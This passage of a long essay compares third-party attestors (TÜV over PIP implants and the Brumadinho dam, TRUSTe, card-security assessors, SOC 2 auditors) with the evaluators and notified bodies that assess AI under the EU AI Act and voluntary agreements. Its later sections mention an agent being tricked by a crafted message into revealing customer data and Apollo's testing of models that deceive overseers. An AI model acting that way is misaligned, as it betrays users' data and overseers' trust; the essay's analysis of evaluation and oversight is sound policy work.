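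The compensation is modest for each woman but large in total. In 2021 the court of appeal in Aix-en-Provence accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 who could not show that they had the certified model (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). The same court later awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 (Reuters, *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023). In January 2024 a court ordered TÜV to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 claimants, most of them British, which is a similar average (Implant-Register, *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros*, 2024).

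At €16,555 each, compensating the 13,456 women would cost about €223 million, and compensating 400,000 would cost €6.6 billion. TÜV could not have set its fees to cover the larger sum. Since 2023, the French courts have continued to accept that the certifier could be liable for failing to make inspections that might have revealed the defect. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite Cour de cassation rulings to this effect from January and June 2024.

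### The Medical Devices Regulation and its queues

The EU replaced its old rules with the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, which took effect in May 2021. Several of its provisions appear to address what went wrong at PIP. Under the regulation's standard procedure for high-risk devices, a notified body must make a surprise visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product. For devices in the highest risk class, it must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities bought match the number of finished devices. A lead auditor generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

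Notified bodies also face closer supervision. Experts from the Commission and other countries join the national authority in assessing a body before it qualifies. The authority then checks the body every year and reviews a sample of its files on manufacturers' products, much as PCAOB inspectors review audits. Notified bodies must carry liability insurance, and a manufacturer applying to one must disclose any earlier refusal by another. But the regulation did not give patients an EU-wide right to sue a notified body, so a case like Schmitt's would still depend on national law.

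The stricter requirements reduced the number of bodies that could issue certificates. The old system had about 80 in 2012, but only about 20 had qualified under the new regulation when it took effect. The Commission reported that by October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates. More than 17,000 old certificates were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. In 2023, the EU extended the deadlines for many existing devices to the end of 2027 or 2028. Some manufacturers had already stopped making specialised products, and doctors who treat children with heart defects reported shortages.

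The evidence about these delays is much better than the evidence about whether devices became safer. Safety is harder to assess because old and new devices remained on sale together during the long transition, and better reporting can make a safer market look more dangerous. A shortage of notified bodies may also reduce their conflict of interest, since one with a waiting list can replace a client it loses. TÜV Rheinland kept its status as a notified body and later qualified under the new regulation. In December 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing parts of the regime, including the five-year limit on certificates.

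### What the AI Act carries over

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies the same model to some AI systems. To become a notified body under Article 31, a firm must be independent of the developer, anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and the developer's competitors. Neither the firm nor the staff responsible for its assessments may help design or sell such systems, or offer consultancy that could compromise their independence. The firm must have enough staff of its own who understand the relevant kinds of AI and data, even if it hires outside experts, because it has to be able to judge the experts' work.

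The firm must also keep what it learns confidential, except from the authority that supervises it, which can demand all relevant documents, including the developer's. This is a sensible answer to the problem of secret evidence, because someone other than the attestor and its client can read it. The authority can also suspend or withdraw the firm's status, and the Commission can step in if it doubts a firm's competence.

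Article 31 of the AI Act requires notified bodies to have "appropriate" liability insurance, unless the state accepts the liability or does the assessment itself, but sets no minimum amount. Choosing one would be hard, since the estimates above for PIP, a single client, run from hundreds of millions to billions of euros. Like the device rules, the Act leaves injured people to rely on national law if they want to sue the notified body.

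The rules for approving notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but those bodies have had little to certify. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk AI from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

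Even then, most of the listed uses will not need a notified body. The developer of a system that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers can assess it internally and declare that it complies. Outside certification is needed mainly for two groups. The first is biometric systems, such as facial recognition, whose developers have not fully applied official standards. The second is AI in products that already need a notified body, including many medical devices. A body that assesses a biometric system under the Act can inspect the data used to train and test it and, as a last resort, the trained model. These powers are stronger than those TÜV used at PIP, but they apply to only a small part of the market.

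### External evaluators for frontier models

A frontier model such as the ones SecureBio tests does not need a notified body's certificate. The Act puts such models under separate rules for general-purpose AI with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in several US state laws. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. A developer that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

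The code asks developers to have independent external evaluators test for systemic risks, including the risk that a model helps someone with biological weapons. Evaluators must know the risk they are testing well, have experience testing models, keep their information secure and agree to keep commercial secrets. They must be independent of the developer in their finances, operations and management. The developer has to give them adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission. This last rule helps evaluators keep their biology questions out of a model's training.

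The requirement has two exceptions. A developer can skip external evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. It must explain its decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The second exception is understandable given the shortage of notified bodies for medical devices. But it lets a developer release a model without an external evaluation, while PIP could not legally have sold an implant without a certificate.

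The code asks much less of evaluators after they have been chosen. No authority approves them in advance or can strike them off a register, and the code does not require them to have insurance. The developer judges whether an evaluator is qualified and explains its choice in a report to the AI Office. That report should include or link to any available evaluator reports, as far as confidentiality allows. Evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, which protects them from a developer that wants to rewrite a bad result. But apart from damage to their reputation, they have little to fear from doing careless work.

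The AI Office can check some of the work indirectly. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from developers, obtain access to a model, and evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. If a developer breaks the rules, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model.

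A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office. Europe appointed 60 of them in June 2026, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and can ask the Office to seek information from the developer. The Office could then repeat an evaluator's biology test on the same version of the model.

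That would be a valuable check on the evaluator's conclusion, but it differs from a PCAOB inspection. The AI Office's powers are over developers, and it does not routinely inspect evaluators' files to see whether they followed their own methods. A careless evaluator would probably escape notice if it happened to reach the right answer, or if it reached the wrong answer about a model the AI Office never tested.

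### Claims after the AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people harmed by AI prove their claims. Courts could have ordered developers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. Under certain conditions, they could also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

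The proposal would not have created a claim against evaluators or notified bodies, so its withdrawal weakens such claims less than it may seem, and mainly indirectly. Documents that a developer had to disclose might have shown what an evaluator had tested and what it had missed, which could have helped a claimant decide whether the evaluator was worth suing.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive partly fills the gap. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. People who suffer injury or certain other losses from a defective product can claim against its maker without proving negligence, and courts can order the maker to disclose evidence. Importers and some sellers can also be liable, but the directive does not make a certifier liable merely for approving the product.

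A claim against an AI evaluator would therefore depend mainly on national law, as the PIP claims did. The Bundesgerichtshof's reasoning could help someone injured by a system that a notified body had certified, because the AI Act also aims to protect health and safety. It would help less against an evaluator working under the code of practice, because the code is voluntary and its commitments apply to developers. In France the claimant would also need evidence of a warning sign that a careful evaluator would have noticed at the time, comparable to PIP's purchasing records.

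## The Brumadinho dam and its stability certificate

The Brazilian unit of TÜV SÜD, a German testing company separate from TÜV Rheinland, declared in June and September 2018 that a mining dam near Brumadinho, in south-eastern Brazil, was stable. The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019, killing about 270 people. TÜV SÜD cannot easily claim ignorance of the risk, because its own engineers had calculated how small the dam's safety margin was.

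### What the engineers certified

The dam held back tailings, the wet sand and silt left after a mine separates out its ore. Ferteco began building it in 1976, and the mining company Vale took over Ferteco in 2001. By the end the dam was 86 metres high and held 11.7 million cubic metres of waste, according to Vale's *Clarifications on the Dam I of the Córrego do Feijão Mine*. Its builders used the upstream method, in which each new section of wall rests partly on the tailings already behind it. This method is cheap, but the wall can be no more reliable than the waste under it.

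A 2017 rule of Brazil's federal mining department required owners of mining dams to submit signed stability declarations, some after regular inspections and others after a longer periodic review. TÜV SÜD's June declaration was for the periodic review, and its September declaration was for a regular inspection. The owner chose and paid the outside engineers who signed. Without a positive declaration, the owner could be made to stop using the dam.

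Engineers summarise stability as a factor of safety:

factor of safety = strength available ÷ strength needed to stay standing

A slope with a safety factor of 1 is on the point of failure. With a factor of 1.5, it can lose a third of its strength before it fails, and with 1.3, about 23%.

If a load builds up slowly, water drains out of the tailings and the grains keep pressing against one another. If something suddenly disturbs loose, wet tailings, the water cannot escape in time. It takes over the load from the grains, and the material can start to flow like a liquid, which engineers call liquefaction. A "drained" analysis covers the slow case and an "undrained" analysis covers the sudden one. The Brazilian standard set a minimum safety factor of 1.5 for normal, drained conditions. It set no clear minimum for undrained conditions, although engineers commonly looked for at least 1.3.

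### A factor of 1.09

TÜV SÜD's undrained analysis produced a safety factor of 1.09, meaning the dam could lose only about 8% of its strength before it failed. World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019) adds that the whole dam would have failed at once. The calculation also relied on unreliable measurements of water pressure, and the instruments for detecting movement had not been installed correctly. The true margin could therefore have been larger than 8% or close to zero.

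The audit report disclosed some of this. According to Insurance Journal, it showed cracks in the drainage channels and recommended equipment that could detect tiny movements in the soil, but concluded that the dam met the minimum legal requirements. The declaration gave only that conclusion. BTW Media describes it as a binary result that left out the marginal factors of safety. The people who worked below the dam had no way of knowing that it had been declared stable with a factor of safety of 1.09. An accountant with such poor evidence could have qualified the opinion or declined to give one.

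Brazilian prosecutors say a consultancy called Potamos had already calculated a similarly low factor and would not accept it, and Vale then relied on TÜV SÜD for the periodic review. They also say that when another firm, Tractebel, declined to sign the September declaration, Vale gave that job to TÜV SÜD too. If this is right, Vale was shopping for an attestor much as bond issuers shopped for ratings.

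The prosecutors also rely on an email from May 2018, in which a TÜV SÜD engineer told colleagues that the dam would probably fall short of 1.3. He wrote that, strictly speaking, they could not sign, but that he expected Vale to press them to. Pogust Goodhead, a law firm for the victims, says in *Brumadinho case advances in Germany as court hearing scheduled for May* that other messages from that month suggest staff feared losing Vale's business if they refused. According to the prosecutors, the engineers then adopted a minimum of 1.05 so that they could sign.

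No court has yet ruled on this evidence. Choosing a lower threshold can be an honest professional judgement, but that is hard to believe if the engineers did so after learning that the dam would fail the usual one.

### The collapse

The dam gave way at about 12:28, when many Vale employees were having lunch in a canteen below it. Around 9.7 million cubic metres of tailings, three-quarters of what the dam held, poured out in less than five minutes. The official death toll is 270, but the victims' families count 272 because two of the women who died were pregnant.

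Robertson, de Melo and colleagues investigated the collapse for Vale's lawyers in *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure* (2019). They blamed liquefaction in a steep, wet dam, and thought slow internal movement and heavy rain had together been enough to start the liquefaction. Peter Robertson, who led the panel, said Vale and its consultants had known about the high water level and were slowly lowering it. Vale and its consultants knew less about how iron had bonded the tailings together and made them brittle, according to Claims Journal's *Vale Report Blames Water Level for Brazil Mining Waste Dam Disaster* (2019).

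Other investigators have considered whether drilling into the dam set off the collapse, and Brazil's labour inspectorate, the Auditoria Fiscal do Trabalho, listed it as a possible trigger. A defendant can therefore argue in court that the drilling, not the certificate, caused the deaths. But a safety factor of 1.09 was already a reason to think that a small disturbance might be enough to cause a collapse.

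### TÜV SÜD's defence

TÜV SÜD says its declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time. This is a serious argument because the rules left the undrained threshold largely to the engineer's judgement. The company also says in a statement that the declaration described the dam's condition when Vale received it and came with a very comprehensive report. Vale owned the dam, had the full report and decided what to do about the recommendations. The brittleness Robertson described may also have been hard for any inspector to detect.

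Others had approved the dam before TÜV SÜD did. World Mine Tailings Failures' *Brumadinho Engineering History* traces drainage and construction problems back to 1993 and finds that engineers wrongly affirmed the dam's stability year after year.

The defence is weaker on the purpose of the declaration. The outsider's signature was for the authorities and for people who would never see the report, since Vale could learn what its own consultants had found without it. Vale's former president has relied on similar assurances in his own defence. His lawyers say everything he heard indicated that all the dams were stable, according to Congresso em Foco's *Brumadinho*.

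### What Vale paid and what TÜV SÜD may owe

In 2021 Vale agreed to a R$37.7 billion settlement with the state of Minas Gerais and other public bodies. It had separately paid about R$4 billion to more than 17,500 people by December 2025, according to Itabira Online. In 2023 it paid $55.9 million to settle American charges that it had misled investors about the safety of its dams.

TÜV SÜD has faced much less in Brazil so far. Brazilian media reported in 2019 that a court had frozen R$60 million of its assets, but there seems to have been no final civil judgment or large regulatory fine against it since.

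The main civil case is in Munich, where TÜV SÜD has its headquarters. About 1,500 relatives, survivors and affected municipalities are claiming more than €600 million. An attempt to settle failed in 2021. After a break of several months, the court scheduled hearings for 2, 3 and 10 December 2026 to question two Brazilian engineers and a German one, according to Antenne Bayern's *Münchner Prozess um Dammbruch mit 270 Toten geht weiter*.

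Like the PIP patients, the claimants do not have to show that they relied on the certificate. They argue that if TÜV SÜD had refused to sign, the authorities would have evacuated the area and nobody would have gone to work at the mine. Their case may be easier to prove if the court applies Brazilian environmental law, which can hold even indirect contributors to pollution liable without proof of negligence. They still have to prove causation, and if Vale did replace engineers who would not sign, TÜV SÜD could argue that Vale would have found somebody else to sign.

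### The subsidiary and the parent

A Brazilian subsidiary signed the declarations, but the claimants are suing its German parent. Shareholders, including parent companies, do not normally have to pay a subsidiary's debts, so the court is trying to establish whether the parent was involved in the decision to sign. Its main questions are what the German engineer knew and whether he knew enough to judge that the dam was safe.

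The claimants' lawyer says that Brazilian staff showed the German engineer a presentation about their concerns, and that the decision to certify came immediately afterwards. The first witness, a Brazilian engineer, testified that colleagues had regarded the German as a kind of superior (Knauth 2026, *Unfall*). TÜV SÜD's lawyers declined to comment on the hearing.

Whether the parent company is liable can change whether signing makes financial sense. Suppose, using made-up figures, that refusing to sign would cost the subsidiary €1 million in lost business, that the dam has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that the subsidiary has assets of €10 million. If the subsidiary alone is liable, it can lose no more than those assets, so signing costs it €100,000 on average and it does better by signing. If the whole group is liable for €600 million, signing costs the group €6 million on average and it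 should refuse.

TÜV SÜD could probably survive paying €600 million, which is about two months of the group's revenue. It could not easily pay for the whole disaster, because Vale's settlement and individual payments come to nearly R$42 billion (about €7 billion), roughly twice the group's annual revenue. Even a parent company can therefore be unable to pay all the damages from a catastrophe.

Making the parent's liability depend on its involvement also gives the head office a reason not to review difficult certificates, since a review creates evidence against it and it may be safer in court without one. Making the group liable for any certificate bearing its name would remove that reason, and customers presumably pay more for the name than for the subsidiary's balance sheet.

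### Criminal charges against the signers

People who sign a stability certificate can face criminal charges themselves, whatever their employer can afford to pay. Police arrested two TÜV SÜD engineers four days after the collapse, though a court soon released them. In 2020 state prosecutors charged 16 people with intentional homicide and environmental crimes, 11 of them linked to Vale and five to TÜV SÜD, according to Rede Onda Digital's *Brumadinho*. They also charged both companies. Intentional homicide in Brazil includes knowingly accepting the risk that somebody will die, so prosecutors must show more than bad professional judgement but need not show that an engineer wanted the dam to fail.

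The case has moved slowly. A state court accepted the charges in 2020, but the case moved to the federal courts in 2023, according to MAB (2025), a movement of people affected by dams. The courts divided it into one case about the deaths and two about environmental crimes, one against Vale and the other against TÜV SÜD. Hearings opened on 23 February 2026 and will run until May 2027, according to the federal court TRF6 (2026). After the hearings, a judge will decide whether to send the defendants to a jury. Agência Brasil (2026) listed four TÜV SÜD employees among those who could face a jury.

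Three TÜV SÜD engineers and a Vale engineer asked Brazil's Superior Court of Justice to end the prosecution (Costa 2026, *Brumadinho*). The judges unanimously refused on 16 June 2026 (Carneiro 2026, *Tragédia de Brumadinho*). The Vale engineer had argued that a police forensic report revealed something that might break the link between his conduct and the deaths. Federal prosecutors replied that judging this argument would require examining the evidence in depth (MPF 2026, *Informativo 5/2026*), so it may return at trial.

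Munich prosecutors have been investigating a TÜV SÜD manager for negligent homicide since 2019 but have not charged him. ECCHR, a human rights group that supported the criminal complaint, warns in its statement *Brumadinho-Dammbruch* that the time limit for the case could expire in January 2029.

Nobody has yet been convicted over Brumadinho, almost eight years after the collapse. The case over an earlier dam disaster at Mariana, which killed 19 people in 2015, took even longer. A trial judge acquitted all the defendants in 2024, including the consultancy that had declared the dam stable. In September 2026, an appeals court convicted the mine's operator, Samarco, and three former managers (Fonseca, 2026, *Samarco Convicted on Appeal Over the Mariana Dam Collapse*).

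The threat of prison did not prevent the Brumadinho declarations. In principle it works where damages fail, because an engineer cannot insure against prison or leave it to a subsidiary. Signing a false environmental report was already a crime in Brazil, and prosecutors had charged the Mariana consultancy in 2016, two years before TÜV SÜD's engineers signed. The engineers may have thought a collapse unlikely, or worried more about losing a client that year than about a trial a decade later. Prosecutors can also end up charging the engineer who signed the form but not the manager who made it hard to refuse.

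### Stricter rules and more refusals

Brazil's mining agency banned upstream dams in February 2019 and ordered owners to dismantle existing ones. Congress put the ban into law in 2020 and allowed fines of up to R$1 billion for breaches of the dam safety rules. Many owners missed the original 2022 deadline for removing their upstream dams. The agency also set 1.3 as the minimum factor of safety for undrained conditions, which closed the gap in the rules that TÜV SÜD relies on in its defence. Owners still choose and pay the engineers who certify their dams.

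There is some evidence that engineers became more cautious. Two weeks after the collapse, a consultancy refused to declare another Vale dam stable, and the authorities evacuated nearly 500 people from Barão de Cocais, a town in the same state. That spring the agency stopped the use of more than 50 dams that lacked a valid positive declaration.

It is harder to tell why engineers became more cautious. The arrests had shown them that they could be jailed for signing, but they had also just seen a certified dam kill hundreds of people, and the criteria were changing. A refusal also doesn't prove that a dam was about to fail. The dam above Barão de Cocais was still standing years later, while families who had left in the middle of the night could not go home. An engineer who faces prison for certifying an unsafe dam, but no penalty for rejecting a sound one, will sometimes reject a sound one.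 That may be the better mistake when hundreds of lives are at risk, but it harms the people who have to move.

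## Privacy seals and security assessments

Customers of an online business cannot see what it does with their data or how well it protects them, so many businesses pay outsiders to vouch for them. A bad attestation often harms each victim too little to justify a lawsuit, perhaps through some unwanted email or the trouble of replacing a bank card. So pressure on the attestor has to come from a regulator, a company with larger losses, or the attestor's own profession.

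### TRUSTe's privacy seal

TRUSTe, founded as a nonprofit in 1997, let websites display its seal if their privacy practices met its standards. It offered separate seals for complying with the federal law on children's online privacy and with an arrangement for transferring personal data from the EU to the United States. According to Winston & Strawn's *Seal Program TRUSTe Settles FTC Charges* (2014), TRUSTe claimed to verify every year that each website still complied, including by checking for material changes to the site's privacy policy.

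The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, accused TRUSTe in November 2014 of skipping this annual check. The FTC (2015) counted more than 1,000 missed checks between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe had also let websites keep calling it a nonprofit after it became a for-profit business in 2008. It paid $200,000 to settle without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The settlement barred TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process. TRUSTe also had to send the FTC a detailed annual account of how it rechecked children's websites, according to EPIC's *FTC Fines TRUSTe, Privacy Certification Company* (2014).

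The payment comes to less than $200 per missed check, which may be less than TRUSTe saved by not doing the work. But if TRUSTe broke the FTC order, it could face a civil penalty for each violation. In 2017 TRUSTe paid New York's attorney general a further $100,000 over inadequate checks of children's websites.

The FTC relied on a general ban on deceptive business practices, so it only had to show that TRUSTe had not done what it promised. That is much easier than proving that TRUSTe had been careless by professional standards, and it did not require evidence that any certified website had misused data. But this approach works only against an attestor that has made a specific promise. If TRUSTe had promised only to check each website when it joined, it could have skipped the later checks without deceiving anybody.

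### Were certified websites safer?

Benjamin Edelman, in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, tested whether sites with the TRUSTe seal were more trustworthy than sites without it. He took more than 500,000 of the most popular websites, as reported by a large internet provider, and looked up each one in SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as unwanted software and spam. According to SiteAdvisor's data, 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The gap remained after he controlled for each site's popularity and, in a basic way, its type.

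Most certified sites were fine, but a user who treated the seal as a good sign was more likely to end up on a bad site. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. A dubious site gains much more from a seal than a well-known shop that customers already trust, so dubious sites have the strongest reason to apply, and they get in if the certifier checks applicants only lightly.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study, saying that an average of 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. These figures show that TRUSTe did some screening, but not that it caught the worst applicants. TRUSTe could more fairly have objected that its seal concerned privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor looked for a wider range of bad behaviour. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed.

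The later version of his study, *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found the same pattern among complex commercial sites alone. It also found that BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, had some positive value. This comparison suggests that the problem was TRUSTe's light checks rather than the idea of a seal.

### Savvis, Trustwave and stolen card numbers

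Visa and the other card networks require companies that handle card data to meet security standards, and the larger companies need an outside assessor to confirm that they do. If thieves steal the data, the networks can charge the bank that gave the company access to the card system. That bank may lose millions, so it has a much stronger reason to sue than a cardholder does.

Merrick Bank would use CardSystems, a card payment processor, only if CardSystems was certified under Visa's security programme. According to Hunton's *Liability for Data Security Auditors* (2009), the technology company Savvis assessed CardSystems in 2004 and reported that its security was sufficient and followed industry best practices. Visa certified CardSystems soon afterwards. In 2005 CardSystems disclosed a breach that had exposed 40 million cards.

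Merrick sued Savvis in May 2008 for $16 million, most or all of which Merrick had paid to the card networks to cover other banks' claims (InfoLawGroup's *Security Assessor Sued in CardSystems Breach* (2009)). Merrick alleged negligence and negligent misrepresentation, the same kinds of claim that investors bring against auditors. It said CardSystems had inadequate firewalls, kept data it should have deleted and failed to encrypt that data, all of which obviously broke Visa's rules (American Banker's *Merrick Suit Against Savvis Advances*).

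Savvis replied that Merrick had failed to state a proper claim and had sued too late. InfoLawGroup's *Merrick Bank v. Savvis Update* (2009) explains that Merrick had sued CardSystems in January 2006, so Savvis argued that Merrick should have known by then that it might also have a claim against the assessor. The time limit was two years, and Merrick had waited 28 months. In January 2010, a federal judge in Arizona refused to dismiss the case, but there seems to have been no trial verdict on whether Savvis had been careless.

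In March 2014 two banks sued the retailer Target and another assessor, Trustwave, after thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from Target. The banks alleged that Trustwave had missed weaknesses in Target's systems. Trustwave denied that Target had outsourced its data security to Trustwave, and the banks dropped the case within about two weeks. In 2018 two insurers sued Trustwave for $30 million they had paid out after a breach at Heartland, a payment processor Trustwave had certified. Trustwave denied responsibility, and that suit does not seem to have produced a judgment on the quality of its work either.

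Assessors' contracts often limit what a client can recover and state that an assessment does not guarantee security. The same limits usually apply to an insurer that takes over the client's claim. Such a limit would not automatically have bound Merrick, which had signed no contract with Savvis. But if a report states that only the client may rely on it, the assessor can argue that it owed no duty to anyone else.

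### Who stands behind a SOC 2 report

Companies that buy software or online services now often ask the seller for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, an accountant's opinion on how the seller protects its systems and data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main membership body, sets the criteria. A Type 1 report covers the design of the seller's controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over several months.

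Mondaq's *SOC 2 Isn’t a Software Feature* stresses that only an independent, licensed accounting firm can issue a SOC 2 report. Such a firm has more to lose than TRUSTe had, because a state board can suspend or revoke its licence and the AICPA can discipline members who break its professional standards. The firm must also normally undergo peer review, in which another accounting firm examines a sample of its work and grades it pass, pass with deficiencies or fail.

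The PCAOB does not inspect SOC 2 work, because a SOC 2 report is not an audit of a listed company's accounts. The work is subject to peer review instead, a system closer to the one under which Deloitte approved Arthur Andersen in 2001.

| | PCAOB inspection | Peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the work | The PCAOB's own inspectors | Another accounting firm, hired by the firm under review |
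| How often | Every year for the largest firms, at least every three years for other firms that audit listed companies | About every three years, after a first review that is normally due 18 months after enrolment |
| What the public can read | Part of every inspection report | Review documents for some firms only |
| What can follow | Referral to enforcement staff, who can seek fines and bans | Training, corrections and further checks, or removal from the programme for failing to cooperate |

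The AICPA says it pursues quality through education and corrective action (AICPA's *Public File Search*). This is reasonable for an honest firm that has made mistakes, but it does little to deter a dishonest one. Even formal discipline can be mild. In a case over a faulty audit of an employee benefit plan, the AICPA admonished the accountant and ordered 21.5 hours of training, among other measures, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*.

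A new firm can also sell reports for more than a year before anyone reviews its work. Pearlman, in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*, points out that customers may mistake enrolment in peer review for a good result, and that the people behind a bad firm could move to a new one and again sell reports before being reviewed.

### The accusations against Delve

Many companies prepare for a SOC 2 report with software that collects evidence and supplies draft policies, and the vendor introduces them to an auditor. These introductions make the conflict of interest worse. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a vendor sends an auditor 200 clients a year, each paying $5,000. Losing one client by being strict would cost the auditor $5,000 a year, but losing the vendor's referrals would cost it $1 million. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* warns accountants about deals that make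 them financially dependent on a vendor or let the vendor control their access to evidence.

Delve, an American startup valued at $300 million, promised to get clients through the process in days. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, accused the company in *Delve* of inventing evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions for them. DeepDelver also alleged that its supposedly American auditors were Indian firms that worked through US shell companies and approved whatever they received. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and shared a typo.

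Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the allegations "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance. Delve said its reports looked alike because they used standard industry templates (Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*). Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed Delve, cut ties with it, and a class action followed. No court or regulator seems to have ruled on whether Delve faked anything.

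The template defence is plausible for some of the wording, since many small software companies use the same cloud services and similar controls, but it would help the auditors less. In Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, an AICPA official explains that an auditor breaks professional standards if it ignores each client's own risks and produces identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. If the leaked reports are genuine and the audit work was as uniform as the reports suggest, the auditors could have broken those standards even if no one fabricated evidence.

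According to Pearlman, the AICPA promised to act against any members among Delve's auditors who turned out to be unlicensed, outside peer review or in breach of its standards. No discipline of these auditors appears to have become public by early December 2026. Probo's *An open letter to AICPA and ISO accreditation bodies* (2026) claims that no SOC 2 audit firm has faced meaningful discipline, despite repeated complaints. Probo sells compliance services and has an interest in attacking cheap competitors, but the AICPA could easily refute the claim with an example.

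In May 2026 the AICPA warned peer reviewers that examining a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. A reviewer who sees signs of trouble, such as reports finished implausibly fast, may now pull about five files from different partners and compare them with one another and with earlier years. This is sensible, because a copied file can look fine until someone compares it with the original. The SEC accused BF Borgers of similar copying in its company audits. It had the power to ban that firm from auditing listed companies nationwide, but the power to stop a firm from doing SOC 2 work belongs mainly to the state boards.

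The rules for the work are also changing. The AICPA is taking comments on a proposed update of the SOC 2 criteria until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026)). A separate draft would strengthen the requirements on evidence and risk assessment, but it was not yet final in late August, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026).

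### Adding tests of AI agents to SOC 2

In October 2026 the AICPA began a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The offering combines a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC-1, a standard for the security, safety and reliability of agents. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the agents are tested again every quarter. Her firm sells this kind of work and in February became the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor.

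The accounting licence covers the SOC 2 half. Zeltser explains that a SOC 2 report deals with a company's general controls, such as who can log in to its systems, and leaves out the risks particular to AI agents. Even if every employee's access is properly controlled, a stranger could use a cleverly worded message to trick an agent into revealing customers' data. AIUC-1 includes the tests for that kind of failure, and AIUC itself accredits the auditors who carry them out.

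The same firm may both issue the SOC 2 opinion and test the AI agent. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, announced in November that it had become a fully accredited AIUC-1 assessor. It risks its accounting licence if it signs a careless SOC 2 opinion, but if it tests an agent carelessly, the most direct threat is losing its AIUC accreditation. A customer who sees the AICPA's name on the joint offering could easily assume that the accounting profession's discipline applies equally to both.

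Unlike TRUSTe, AIUC could lose money through lenient testing if it has to bear part of the cost when an insured agent fails. The strength of this incentive depends on AIUC's share of the losses, since it also gains business when more companies pass. The quarterly tests also cost money, and TRUSTe's record shows how easily a certifier can let promised checks lapse. The FTC could probably treat skipped retests as deception, but it would find it much harder to challenge a test that was done on time but badly.

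## What today's AI evaluators answer for

An accountant who signs a careless SOC 2 report can lose their licence, and AIUC can lose money when an agent it insures fails. The organisations that test frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, seldom face either risk. Most of them work under voluntary agreements with developers, which largely determine what an evaluator can see and publish.

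### Who pays and who grants access

METR gets most of its money from donations by foundations and individuals, and a little from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies. It also needs their cooperation. Of the 15 evaluation reports listed in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, 12 involved the developer. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download and test without permission.

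Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people using or supervising them, also needs an invitation to see an unreleased model. Apollo Research (2026) says several companies have chosen to provide such access.

Commercial evaluators usually charge the developer. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, though when it announced the deal it said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic's own criteria say that an evaluator should not own shares in the company it assesses or depend on it. Accenture's annual revenue is about $70 billion, so it hardly depends on this fee. But the two companies also have other business together. In December 2025 they announced a joint group to help Accenture's clients use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Andersen also had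 other business with Enron, and earned more from it than from the audit.

Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which belongs to Britain's technology ministry, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. AI developers therefore don't pay them a fee, but must still invite them in, since OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both bodies as voluntary. When the British government set up its institute in 2023, it said the institute would not declare particular systems safe.

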